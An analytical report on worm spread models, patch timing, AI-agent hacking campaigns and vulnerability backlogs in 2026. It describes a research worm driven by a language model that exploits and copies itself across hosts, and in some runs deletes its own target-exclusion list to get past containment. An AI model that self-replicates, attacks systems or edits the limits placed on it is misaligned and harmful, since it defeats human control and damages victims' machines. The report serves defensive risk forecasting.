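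Slammer was not written to damage the machines it infected, but its traffic contributed to canceled flights and failed cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour. Blocking it relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine.

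Slammer also widened the range of software that attackers could target with a worm. Before it, security researchers considered programs on fewer than about 20,000 machines fairly safe, because random probes would seldom find one of those machines. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many machines in under an hour.

### The two-factor model

The logistic curve only rises, but the number of Code Red probes fell during the worm's last five hours. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, attributed the decline to people cleaning infected machines and patching or disconnecting vulnerable ones, and to the worm's traffic overloading routers, which slowed its probes.

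Their model tracks the share of machines that are infected now (i), the share that the worm has ever infected (j), and the share that are still vulnerable and uninfected (s):

di/dt = K (1 − i)³ s i − c i

ds/dt = −K (1 − i)³ s i − m s j

The factor (1 − i)³ represents congestion. When 30% of the machines are infected at once, each spreads the worm at about a third of the original speed. The term c i represents cleaning, and m s j represents protecting machines the worm has not reached. Because protection grows with j, awareness spreads like a second epidemic that follows the first. This matches how owners patched after Slapper and after Code Red's return.

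The infected share starts to fall once K (1 − i)³ s drops below c, when people clean machines faster than the worm infects new ones. If K is below c from the beginning, the infected share never grows. Zou and colleagues note that most worms die out without infecting many computers.

The logistic fit implies that Code Red had infected nearly all vulnerable machines by about 19:00 UTC on 19 July, while the two-factor model implies about 60%. Nobody counted the vulnerable machines that escaped, so neither estimate can be checked directly. The two-factor model matches the fall in probes, but it has several extra parameters that Zou and colleagues chose to fit the same outbreak.

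Their main evidence for human action is that more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines had stopped probing before midnight. Some of these may not have been cleaned, because Moore and colleagues found that most infected machines stopped probing in the last hour before midnight and attributed the sharp rise in inactive machines to the worm's programmed halt. Still, the simpler model probably overestimates the final size of an outbreak that lasts long enough for people to respond.

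### Patching during the outbreak

Zou and colleagues solved their equations numerically. A simpler version shows how fast patching has to be to stop a worm. Suppose the unpatched share follows the exponential curve, exp(−t/P), now with t and P in hours. While the worm has infected only a small part of the population, the number of infected machines, I, follows

dI/dt = K exp(−t/P) I

Growth slows as targets disappear. Integrating from an initial number I₀ gives

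I(t) = I₀ exp(K P (1 − exp(−t/P)))

As t grows, the inner exponential vanishes, leaving

final infections = I₀ exp(K P) = I₀ exp(K / patch rate)

because the patch rate is 1/P. If the patch also cleans infected machines, the number that the worm ever infects is I₀ (exp(KP) − 1) / (KP), which still grows almost exponentially. The table gives both figures for a worm with Code Red's K of 1.8 per hour that starts from one machine.

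| Mean patch time P | K × P | Infected, patch only protects | Infected, patch also cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 3.6 | 37 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 7.2 | 1,300 | 190 |
| 5 hours | 9.0 | 8,100 | 900 |

Each extra hour of patch time multiplies the infections in the third column by about six. The formula stops working when it gives more infections than there are machines. For 359,000 machines, that happens when K × P exceeds 12.8, which means P is longer than about seven hours. When patching takes longer than that, the worm runs out of targets mainly because it has already infected them.

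*On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) derives the same relationship for a more detailed system, in which servers pass on alerts about a worm and send patches to the machines in their part of the network. In this system, the number of machines eventually infected grows approximately exponentially with the ratio of infection rate to patch rate. The patch rate needed to keep infections below a given limit grows only logarithmically with the number of servers.

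They worked out how often machines have to check for automatic updates, and concluded that automatic patching is feasible if something limits how fast machines can send probes. By the simple formula, K × P must be less than 6.9 to keep an outbreak from one machine below 1,000 infections. That allows a P of 3.8 hours against Code Red but only about a minute against Slammer. If the network had limited Slammer to Code Red's 11 probes per second, Slammer's K would have been about 0.7 per hour, and a P of 10 hours would have been enough.

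Real update systems are slower than that, even at their best. Windows Update delivered a patch to 80% of its users within 24 hours, which implies a P of about 15 hours and, against Code Red, a K × P of 27. With this P, infections would stay below 1,000 only if the worm spread about four times slower than Code Red. A company with a P of 30 days, patching at its normal pace, would reach only 2% of its machines during a 14-hour outbreak, so nearly all the benefit would come from machines patched before the worm started.

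### Patches that spread from machine to machine

A worm spreads exponentially because each infected machine infects others, and a patch can spread exponentially too if patched machines pass it on. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, by Shakkottai and Srikant, compares this approach with sending patches from a fixed number of servers. In their example, a worm with Code Red's infection rate, K, attacks about 360,000 machines. With fixed servers, about 200,000 machines are infected after seven hours and clearing the worm takes about 25 hours, even if each server can deliver 300 patches in the time an infected machine takes to cause one infection.

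If machines pass the patch to one another at twice the worm's speed, the worm peaks at only about 1,000 infections and is gone in about five hours. A patch that spreads g times as fast as the worm reaches N machines in a time of about ln N / (gK), where K is the worm's growth rate. In that time, the worm grows to about N to the power 1/g. For 360,000 machines, that is about 600 infections when g is 2 and about 5,000 when g is 1.5. If g is 1 or less, the worm infects a large share of the machines despite the patch.

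The calculation assumes that a patch exists when only a few machines are infected and that every machine accepts it. Spreading patches also puts a load on the network. Eshghi, Khouzani and colleagues (2014) recount in *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics* that Welchia, a worm released to fight the Blaster worm, quickly destabilized important parts of the internet. They worked out the patching policy that minimizes the combined burden of infections and network load. If each extra unit of patching effort adds no more burden than the last, the best policy is to patch at full speed until a certain time and then stop. If the burden rises faster than the effort, patching should slow down gradually. In their model, groups of machines can spread the worm at different speeds, and the best stopping time can differ between groups.

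Welchia installed itself without asking the owners. *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems* (Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2026) models a defensive worm for household devices connected to the internet that enters a device, notifies the owner and waits. If the owner does nothing, the worm becomes active, spreads for a while, patches the device and deletes itself. If owners tend to act about as quickly as the waiting period ends, half of the worm's copies never spread, so it has to spread twice as fast to protect the same share of devices.

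Even a defensive worm that does not wait has to spread faster than the malicious worm to keep the malicious worm from taking hold. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that an effective defensive worm would have to behave in ways that conflict with its ethical purpose. It would also conflict with an EU directive that makes it a crime to enter or change other people's devices without permission. A company can avoid the legal problem by spreading patches among its own machines.

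### When the worm is released

Most patching takes weeks and most outbreaks take hours, so patching affects an outbreak mainly by reducing the number of machines that are vulnerable when the worm starts. A worm released t days after the patch can infect only the unpatched share u(t), and its K is proportional to that share. Its makers can't release it until they have an exploit, so a shorter exploit time allows an earlier release, when more machines are unpatched.

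WannaCry started spreading 59 days after the patch came out. If the unpatched share had a half-life of 30 days, 26% of the machines would still be vulnerable on day 59, compared with 98% on day 1. Releasing the worm on day 1 instead would make the vulnerable population, and K with it, 3.8 times as large. With a half-life of 100 days, the shares would be 66% and 99%, and the vulnerable population and K would be only 1.5 times as large.

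The table applies this to a million machines that have the flaw on the day of the patch. The worm starts from one machine and spreads as efficiently as Code Red, with K adjusted for the number of vulnerable machines.

| Half-life of the unpatched share | Release | Vulnerable machines | K per hour | Infected after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 59 | 256,000 | 1.3 | 47 |
| 30 days | Day 1 | 977,000 | 4.9 | 696,000 |
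| 100 days | Day 59 | 664,000 | 3.3 | 21,000 |
| 100 days | Day 1 | 993,000 | 5.0 | 751,000 |

If nobody interferes, the worm infects almost all vulnerable machines within a day in each case, so the earlier release leads to 3.8 times as many infections with the shorter half-life and 1.5 times as many with the longer one. If defenders can stop the worm after three hours, the earlier release leads to about 15,000 times as many infections with the shorter half-life and 35 times as many with the longer one. These ratios are much larger because early growth is exponential in K, so a moderate increase in K greatly increases the number of infections at a fixed early time. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to defenders who patch and respond quickly, because those defenders lose the hours in which they could have stopped the outbreak.

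Three hours would be a very fast response, since even WannaCry's kill switch came only on the evening of the first day. Faster exploit writing would also remove only part of the delay before a worm. EternalBlue was public for the last 28 of the 59 days between the patch and WannaCry. If it had been public on the day of the patch and the worm had still followed 28 days later, the vulnerable population would have been 2.0 times as large with the 30-day half-life, rather than 3.8 times.

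Past worms give some reason to think that the release date matters less than the 30-day figure suggests. The Zotob worm of 2005 started soon after the flaw it used became public, but Schneier (2005), in *The Zotob Worm*, doubted that the timing made a difference. He pointed out that worms using six-month-old flaws still found large parts of the internet unpatched, as Slammer had.

Posting to a network operators' mailing list as Ekr, Rescorla argued that an exploit keeps roughly the same value while patching is on a plateau, like the one in his OpenSSL data. Patch curves with a floor support his view. The Slapper worm would have found about the same number of targets if it had been released on any of the 20 days before its actual release, and 1.4 times as many on day 1.

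For desktop programs, attackers had little to gain from faster exploits even before AI. Nappa and colleagues found that, in the median case, owners had patched at most 14% of vulnerable machines by the time an exploit was released. A worm using the exploit that day could have reached at least 86% of them, and an instant exploit would have raised the number by at most about a sixth. But many machines in that study updated slowly. Where automatic updates now patch most machines within a week or two, having an exploit on day 1 instead of day 20 makes a much larger difference to how many machines a worm can reach.

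### Networks and attackers that don't fit the equations

The equations treat every unpatched machine as a target, but firewalls keep many of them out of a worm's reach. Staniford and colleagues left out any spread inside private networks. For a forecast of an outbreak's first hours, N should include only unpatched machines that the worm can reach from the internet. Once one machine behind a firewall is infected, the firewall no longer protects the others, and K can be much higher there because the vulnerable machines share a small range of addresses. The Nimda worm spread widely behind firewalls in September 2001.

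The counts used to fit the models are also uncertain, because an address is not always one machine. Many home and office networks use address translation, which puts all their computers behind one address, so a count of addresses misses some infections. Some internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one infected machine can be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red at two million addresses, but never at more than 143,000 within ten minutes. They concluded that addresses are a poor measure of a worm's spread over periods longer than a day. Slammer's total of 74,856 is a minimum, because a mistake in the way the worm chose addresses hid some infected machines from the monitors.

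A single K also leaves out large differences between groups of machines. Active Code Red infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggests that many infected machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running server software. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom, 20% in South Korea and 13% in China, so a worm released that day would have spread faster in South Korea and China than in the United Kingdom.

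Eshghi and colleagues represent such differences by giving every pair of groups its own infection rate. A forecaster would need data on all those rates, which few organizations have even for their own network.

The newer IPv6 system has so many addresses that random probing would almost never find a machine. K still describes how fast a worm grows there, but a forecaster cannot use the probe formula to calculate it from probe rates and the number of addresses.

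Attackers also have good reasons not to release a worm, since it attracts attention and so prompts owners to patch. A criminal who wants to extort chosen companies, or a spy who wants to stay hidden, can gain more by using the same exploit quietly. Large outbreaks were uncommon even when worms were most familiar. Schneier called Zotob the first major one since January 2004, although a reader objected that he had overlooked Sasser, from May of that year. A forecast of worm damage therefore needs a separate estimate of how often somebody releases a worm. That estimate is probably less certain than K or the unpatched share because there are so few cases.

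## Attacks run by AI agents and worms that write their own exploits

Faster exploit writing lets an attack start sooner after a patch is released, when more machines are still unpatched. AI can also change other inputs to a spread model, such as how many machines an attacker can break into and how much work each one takes. Anthropic (2026) reviewed misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that AI-written exploits were a danger, but that the larger risk came from attackers using AI at every stage of an attack.

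### The PaperCut campaign

Between 31 August and 2 September 2026, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to attack servers running PaperCut's print-management software. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, published a timeline of the attack. Other attackers had already used two flaws in the software as zero-days, but this attacker, who was probably Russian-speaking, began after the flaws were public. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents.

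| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker starts work |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in, in Australia |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts, with 11 organizations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers breached |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 servers |

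The attacker took just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to a first victim, so most of the delay between disclosure and attack came before the attacker began. The 26-second burst is weaker evidence of what AI adds, because an ordinary script can also run a finished exploit against many servers at once. The agents probably saved more time during preparation, when they developed and tested the exploits in parallel with work on the target list.

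*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports 395 organizations in its headline and 440 servers in its summary. Both figures come from GreyNoise, which linked 425 of the 440 installations to 395 named organizations, some of which had more than one. It could not link the other 15 to a named organization, so the true number of organizations is probably a little above 395.

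The victims were in 48 countries, and 204 of the 440 installations belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, probably because PaperCut has many customers in education. The attacker had tried to exclude 28 countries, but 20 of the victims were in eight of them. The agents stole login credentials from 280 installations and gained full control of the wider network at only 12. They could probably have taken over more networks, because the attacker did not follow up on every break-in. A web firewall blocked at least one attempt.

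The full campaign started five days after the advisory. With a P of 30 days, 85% of the vulnerable PaperCut servers would still have been unpatched by then, compared with 49% for a P of 7 days. If the attacker had started on the day of the advisory, they would have had 1.2 times as many targets at the slower patching rate and twice as many at the faster one.

### Why a campaign grows in a straight line

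The breached PaperCut servers did not go on to attack others. GreyNoise traced the campaign to two internet addresses, so a new victim added nothing to the attacker's speed. If a campaign breaks into r servers per hour, the total after t hours is

victims = r × t, until the list of targets runs out

In a worm's early phase, by contrast, the total grows as exp(Kt), because every infected machine joins the attack.

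After the opening burst, the number of breached PaperCut servers grew roughly linearly. It rose from 78 to at least 223 over the next 14 hours, or about 11 an hour. The remaining break-ins took another 16.5 hours, at about 13 an hour. The second half of the attack took slightly longer than the first, whereas exponential growth would have made it much shorter. The campaign took 31 hours to breach all 440 servers, but would have taken 17 minutes at the speed of the first 26 seconds. Performance problems and a software bug during the first day may explain part of the difference.

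The target list limits the total number of break-ins. Before the first break-in, the attacker had 1,005 candidate addresses, some of which had probably never been vulnerable, and the agents kept refining the list. Running twice as many agents would double the rate of break-ins and the cost, but would not raise the limit.

Patching half of the machines before a worm starts halves K, which gives the unpatched machines more time before the worm reaches them. In a campaign, the same patching only halves the attacker's list of targets, and the attacker reaches the remaining servers at least as soon as before. However, defenders can stop a campaign by cutting off the few machines that direct it.

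The line can bend upward if one attack draws in other attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, which cites the PaperCut campaign, gives a formula for the expected number of attackers working on one flaw:

attackers on day t = (b / k) × (exp(kt) − 1)

Here b is the number of attackers who arrive independently each day, and k is the rate at which each active attacker attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers leave. If one attacker a day arrives independently, a k of 0.1 gives 191 attackers after 30 days. If k is zero, the number grows linearly to 30. If k is −0.1, it levels off at about 10. A forecaster who sees steady growth in one campaign therefore cannot assume that attacks on the flaw as a whole will grow steadily.

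### A worm that chooses its own way in

WannaCry and Slammer could infect only machines with the specific flaw their makers had chosen. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm without that limit. A language model examines each machine, picks a weakness and writes an attack for it. The worm then installs a copy of itself, which does the same to other machines. The researchers withheld the details that would help someone rebuild it.

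The researchers released the worm in an isolated virtual network of 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated household devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run, and which fits on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU). Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days without human help.

| Average per run | Number | Share of the 33 hosts |
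|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Hosts taken over with administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% |
| Hosts running a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues' worm took over 70% of the network, or 23.1 of 33 hosts. They report 73.8% because they divided by the 31.3 flaws identified, which gives the success rate after identification. Their figure for copying, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 hosts.

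The runs reached about five generations on average, counting the copies that the original worm installed as the first. Two of the 15 runs reached a seventh.

The worm took over its target in 44% of attempts and copied itself in 88% of those takeovers, so about 39% of attempts succeeded at both. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the combined rate at roughly 37%. In two-thirds of the failed takeovers, the model chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty attack code. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, so the takeover rate is likely to rise.

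Repeated attempts made up for much of this. Three of the hosts had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm took over these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). With three such hosts in each of 15 runs, it had 45 chances to take one over. If it never took over the same host twice in a run, it succeeded in 41 of those 45 cases (91%).

Those three hosts also show how a worm could keep up with new flaws without retraining its model. The worm looked up public information about each flaw while it was running. For two of the flaws, it found a document with published exploit instructions, so it didn't have to work out the exploit from the patch alone. Its E for such flaws depends partly on how soon somebody else publishes an exploit.

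Guan and colleagues left one run out of their averages because they had accidentally included the network's management passwords in the worm's files. The worm found the passwords and shared them among its copies, and it then spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut down every copy except one they had missed, which still had the passwords and started a second outbreak. In the two-factor model, cleaning infected machines shrinks an outbreak gradually, but this run suggests that cleaning has to be almost complete, or that defenders also have to change the stolen passwords.

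In other runs, the worm found the list in its own code of machines it was not supposed to attack and deleted the address of its next target. The outer layers of containment, which the worm could not reach, blocked those attempts. A kill switch in WannaCry's own code stopped it, but forecasters should not count on a similar switch working in a worm that can rewrite itself.

### Five days to reach half the network

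The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 hosts. Going from one host to 16 or 17 takes about four doublings, so the average doubling time was about 30 hours. Code Red doubled every 23 minutes, based on its fitted K, and Slammer doubled in under nine seconds. The new worm was slower because the model had to answer hundreds of requests for every target, while the older worms sent the same attack to each address.

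A single doubling time describes this growth only roughly, though. Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first, then slowed as the easier hosts ran out. At about 3.3 hosts a day, going from one host to two takes seven hours, and going from eight to 16 takes more than two days.

The way the researchers supplied computing power may explain the straight line. Copies of the worm sent their model requests to a shared pool of GPUs instead of running the model on the machines they had taken over. The pool could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, so new copies added attackers without adding computing power, which made the worm resemble the PaperCut campaign. The researchers acknowledge that the pool probably made the early spread faster than a single GPU would have. It may also have hidden exponential growth that would appear if the worm kept gaining GPUs.

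At this speed, patching during an outbreak becomes useful again. A 30-hour doubling time gives a K of 0.56 per day. By the formula for a worm that spreads while owners patch, an outbreak from one machine stays below 1,000 infections if P is less than about 12 days. For Code Red, P had to be under four hours. The comparison assumes exponential growth and a patch for every weakness the worm can use. The second assumption is harder to meet.

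### When any one of many flaws is enough

For a worm with a fixed exploit, the number of vulnerable machines, N, depends on one patch diffusion curve. For a worm that can use many flaws, a host is open if it has any one of them. If the flaws are independent and flaw i is still unpatched on a share uᵢ of hosts, then

share of hosts open = 1 − (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂) × … × (1 − uₙ)

If ten flaws are each unpatched on 10% of hosts, then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of hosts are vulnerable to a worm that can use any of them. Patching one flaw everywhere would stop a worm that relied on that flaw alone, but it lowers the 65% only to 61%. Halving the unpatched share of all ten lowers it to 40%. To get back to 10%, owners would have to cut the unpatched share of every flaw to about 1%.

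In practice, missed patches are correlated. A company that misses one patch is likely to miss others, and a machine that skips one of Microsoft's monthly releases stays open to every flaw that the release fixed. If 10% of hosts miss each of ten patches, the share of hosts left open can range from 10%, when the same hosts miss all ten, to 100%, when no host misses more than one.

The table also includes an intermediate case in which a neglected fifth of the hosts each have a 40% chance of having any given flaw and the rest have a 2.5% chance, which again averages 10%. The last column assumes that the worm tries each open flaw once and succeeds 44% of the time.

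| Ten flaws, each on 10% of hosts | Hosts with an open flaw | Hosts taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 36% |
| Concentrated in a neglected fifth | 38% | 25% |
| All on the same hosts | 10% | 10% |

Correlation greatly reduces the number of open hosts, but it also makes each open host easier to break into, because the worm has several ways in. The first two rows therefore differ less in the last column. Using the independent formula without checking for correlation would still exaggerate the danger. A forecaster can avoid this by scanning a sample of hosts and counting those with at least one usable flaw, instead of combining separate patch curves.

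The formula also changes the meaning of the release date. Suppose that new flaws that the worm can use appear in a host's software at a rate of f per day. Each one leaves the host exposed for P² / (P + E) days on average, so, if the flaws are independent,

share of hosts open = 1 − exp(−f × P² / (P + E))

| P | E | One usable flaw a month | Three a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 39% | 78% |
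| 30 days | 1 day | 62% | 95% |
| 7 days | 30 days | 4% | 12% |
| 7 days | 1 day | 18% | 46% |

The share of open hosts stays constant because new flaws replace the ones that owners patch, so the worm's makers gain little by rushing to attack within days of any one patch. With a P of 30 days, tripling the number of usable flaws adds more open hosts than cutting E from 30 days to one. For adaptive worms, the number of flaws the model can exploit may therefore matter more than how fast it exploits each one. Fast patching still helps a lot, as the rows for a P of 7 days show.

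Some of the weaknesses in the experiment were reused passwords and unsafe settings, which have no patch and so no patch curve. The worm's success rate was 55% on these and 52% on published flaws. If 20% of hosts have such a weakness, the 39% in the table's first row rises to 51%. Owners can reduce this exposure only by changing how they run their machines.

### Objections to the worm experiment

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, said in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". The researchers had put at least one weakness in every host on the network. Guan and colleagues agree that this density was artificial. They say they were testing whether the model could reason its way into realistic individual machines, and that they took the weaknesses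 from catalogs of real attacks and common mistakes.

Their reply is reasonable, but it limits how forecasters can use the 62% figure. The worm reached 62% of open hosts, not 62% of an ordinary network. If 38% of hosts were open, as in the neglected-fifth example, the same success rate would give about 23% of the network. The worm would also waste time on secure hosts, so it would spread more slowly. The test network also let every host reach every other host, which the researchers call a worst case. On the project's web page, Guan and colleagues say even basic barriers between parts of a network would substantially limit the worm's reach.

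The network also had no antivirus software or other active defenses. Agee pointed out that even basic monitoring could detect the worm's repeated scans and exploit attempts. Guan and colleagues reply that they deliberately gave the worm no way to hide and that a criminal could add one. They did not test whether a worm driven by such a small model could stay hidden when more than half of its attempts failed. Five days would also give defenders far more time to notice the worm than they had with Slammer, although the researchers expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten that time.

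The need for computing power is a more serious limit. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a Live Science article about an earlier experiment, an expert said that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving them would create suspicious traffic. Guan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a model that needs one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Infected machines without such a GPU send their requests to those that have one. In a separate test on hosts with real GPUs, the worm started with administrator access and set up its own copy of the model in 69% of 32 attempts.

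The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this slows a worm that runs entirely on stolen machines. Ten simultaneous requests produced 3.3 new hosts a day, and one GPU handled three to six requests, so if computing power limited the speed, each GPU produced about one or two new hosts a day. Five of the 33 hosts were GPU machines. If 69% of captured GPU machines end up running the model, each captured host adds about 0.1 GPUs on average, and the worm doubles every three to seven days. If only one host in a hundred has a suitable GPU, which may be too high for an ordinary office, the worm doubles every 50 to 100 days, and most owners would patch faster than that.

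Spreading the model over many weak devices could loosen this limit. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which a program split itself across 15 Android TV boxes and used a little of each one's power. Such devices also get patches less often than computers. Mousicos gives no speed for the divided program, and exchanging data between the boxes probably makes it slow. According to the article, Anthropic nevertheless expects AI worms within months.

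Blocking access to commercial models would not stop either kind of attack. The worm ran on a downloaded model, and the PaperCut agents used DeepSeek's model.

### AI and the supply of powerful exploits

AI could also help people build worms of the older, faster kind. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that the main obstacle is a shortage of "elite exploits", which work without any action by the user, give the attacker extensive control and affect widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya, a destructive worm that followed it in 2017, both used leaked NSA exploits. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

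This is relevant to how often worms are released, the input that is hardest to estimate from past cases. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms. Better security then made releasing them much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would release worms again if they had the exploits.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop an elite exploit within three months. The median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled in that scenario. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how many attackers would be willing and able to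 act. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative.

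## When flaws are found faster than they can be fixed

Formulas such as P² / (P + E) treat each flaw separately and take the mean patch time, P, as given. But the same people have to fix many flaws, so each new flaw can delay the rest. P therefore depends on how many flaws are waiting, and AI has raised that number quickly in 2026.

### A queue with limited repair capacity

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, covers this situation. In the simplest version, flaws arrive at random, a team fixes them in order of arrival, and the time each fix takes also varies at random. If both kinds of randomness are exponential, the average time from a flaw's arrival to its fix is

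P = 1 / (repair rate − arrival rate)

The wait depends on the team's spare capacity, which is the number of flaws it could fix minus the number it receives. Individual waits follow an exponential curve, so the earlier exposure formula still applies. The table shows a team that can fix 20 flaws a week on average.

| New flaws a week | Mean patch time P | Flaws open on average | Exposure, E = 30 days | Exposure, E = 1 day |
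|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 days | 1 | 0.02 days | 0.3 days |
| 18 | 3.5 days | 9 | 0.4 days | 2.7 days |
| 19 | 7 days | 19 | 1.3 days | 6.1 days |
| 19.8 | 35 days | 99 | 19 days | 34 days |

A 10% increase in flaws, from 18 to 19.8 a week, makes the average wait ten times as long and, with an E of 30 days, makes exposure about 50 times as long. If flaws stayed at 18 a week and E fell from 30 days to one, exposure would be about seven times as long. For a team near its limit, a few more flaws can lengthen exposure more than much faster exploits would.

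When flaws arrive faster than a team can fix them, the average wait keeps growing. A team that receives 25 flaws a week and fixes 20 has 260 waiting after a year, and the next one to arrive will wait 13 weeks. A single large batch can also cause long delays, because a team can reduce it only with spare capacity. When a scan of old code finds 200 flaws at once, a team that can fix 20 a week needs about 100 weeks to catch up if it already receives 18 a week, and 20 weeks if it receives 10.

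Real teams can borrow staff in an emergency, and they don't have to work in order of arrival. Suppose the overloaded team always drops other work for the five most dangerous of its 25 weekly flaws. Those five average about half a day each, while the less dangerous ones pile up. This works only if the team can tell quickly which flaws are dangerous, and checking reports takes time from the same people.

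### What AI found in 2026 and how much of it got fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software in the program's first month. Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

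The public CVE catalog is also growing more than twice as fast as in 2025. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 new records by 9 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the new records, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic, so Anthropic's own reports explain very little of the growth. The count misses much of what Glasswing partners found in their own products because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes, companies can fix such flaws without any public trace.

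Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows that a well-staffed software maker can keep up with a sudden surge in discovered flaws. Its engineers used an earlier Claude model to find 22 security flaws, which they fixed in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). With an early version of Mythos Preview, they found 271 and fixed them all in Firefox 150. Mozilla made 423 fixes in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Users got all 271 fixes in one update, so a surge in flaws need not create a matching surge in work for machine owners.

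Open-source projects have fared much worse. Anthropic scans them with its own models and publishes the results on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the reported and patched totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
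| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and fixed about 23. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The estimate is rough, because the reports go to 680 separate projects and many of the reports were only weeks old in November.

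The low patch count made some observers suspicious in May, including Schneier, who called the data fishy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within its 90-day period for maintainers to prepare a fix, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period has since ended for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may be duplicates, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to duplicate others and that the company stopped counting them.

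VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, far fewer than 629, and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick found that 217 counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, though that does not make its counts wrong.

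VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That is within the range of recent estimates of q, but two cases are too few to show whether flaws found by AI are more or less attractive to attackers than others. The calculation excludes unpatched flaws that remain secret.

### Checking reports takes capacity too

A candidate flaw has to pass through several queues before anyone installs a patch. Somebody has to confirm that it is real, somebody has to report it, and a maintainer has to write, test and release a fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that the company had found more than 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. By 2 November it had found nearly 9,000 more but reviewed only a few hundred more.

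By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws, only 17% of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. The confirmed flaws include some that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Many others had not yet been reported.

The new service lets projects choose to receive results that no human has checked. Of the 5,087 reports sent by November, 3,225 went directly from Anthropic to maintainers in this way or under similar arrangements. This moves part of the backlog from Anthropic to the projects. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the service as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. One project is a small sample, but false reports take up maintainers' time just as real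 ones do. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, producing a plausible report with a model takes little effort, while finding out that the report is wrong takes much more.

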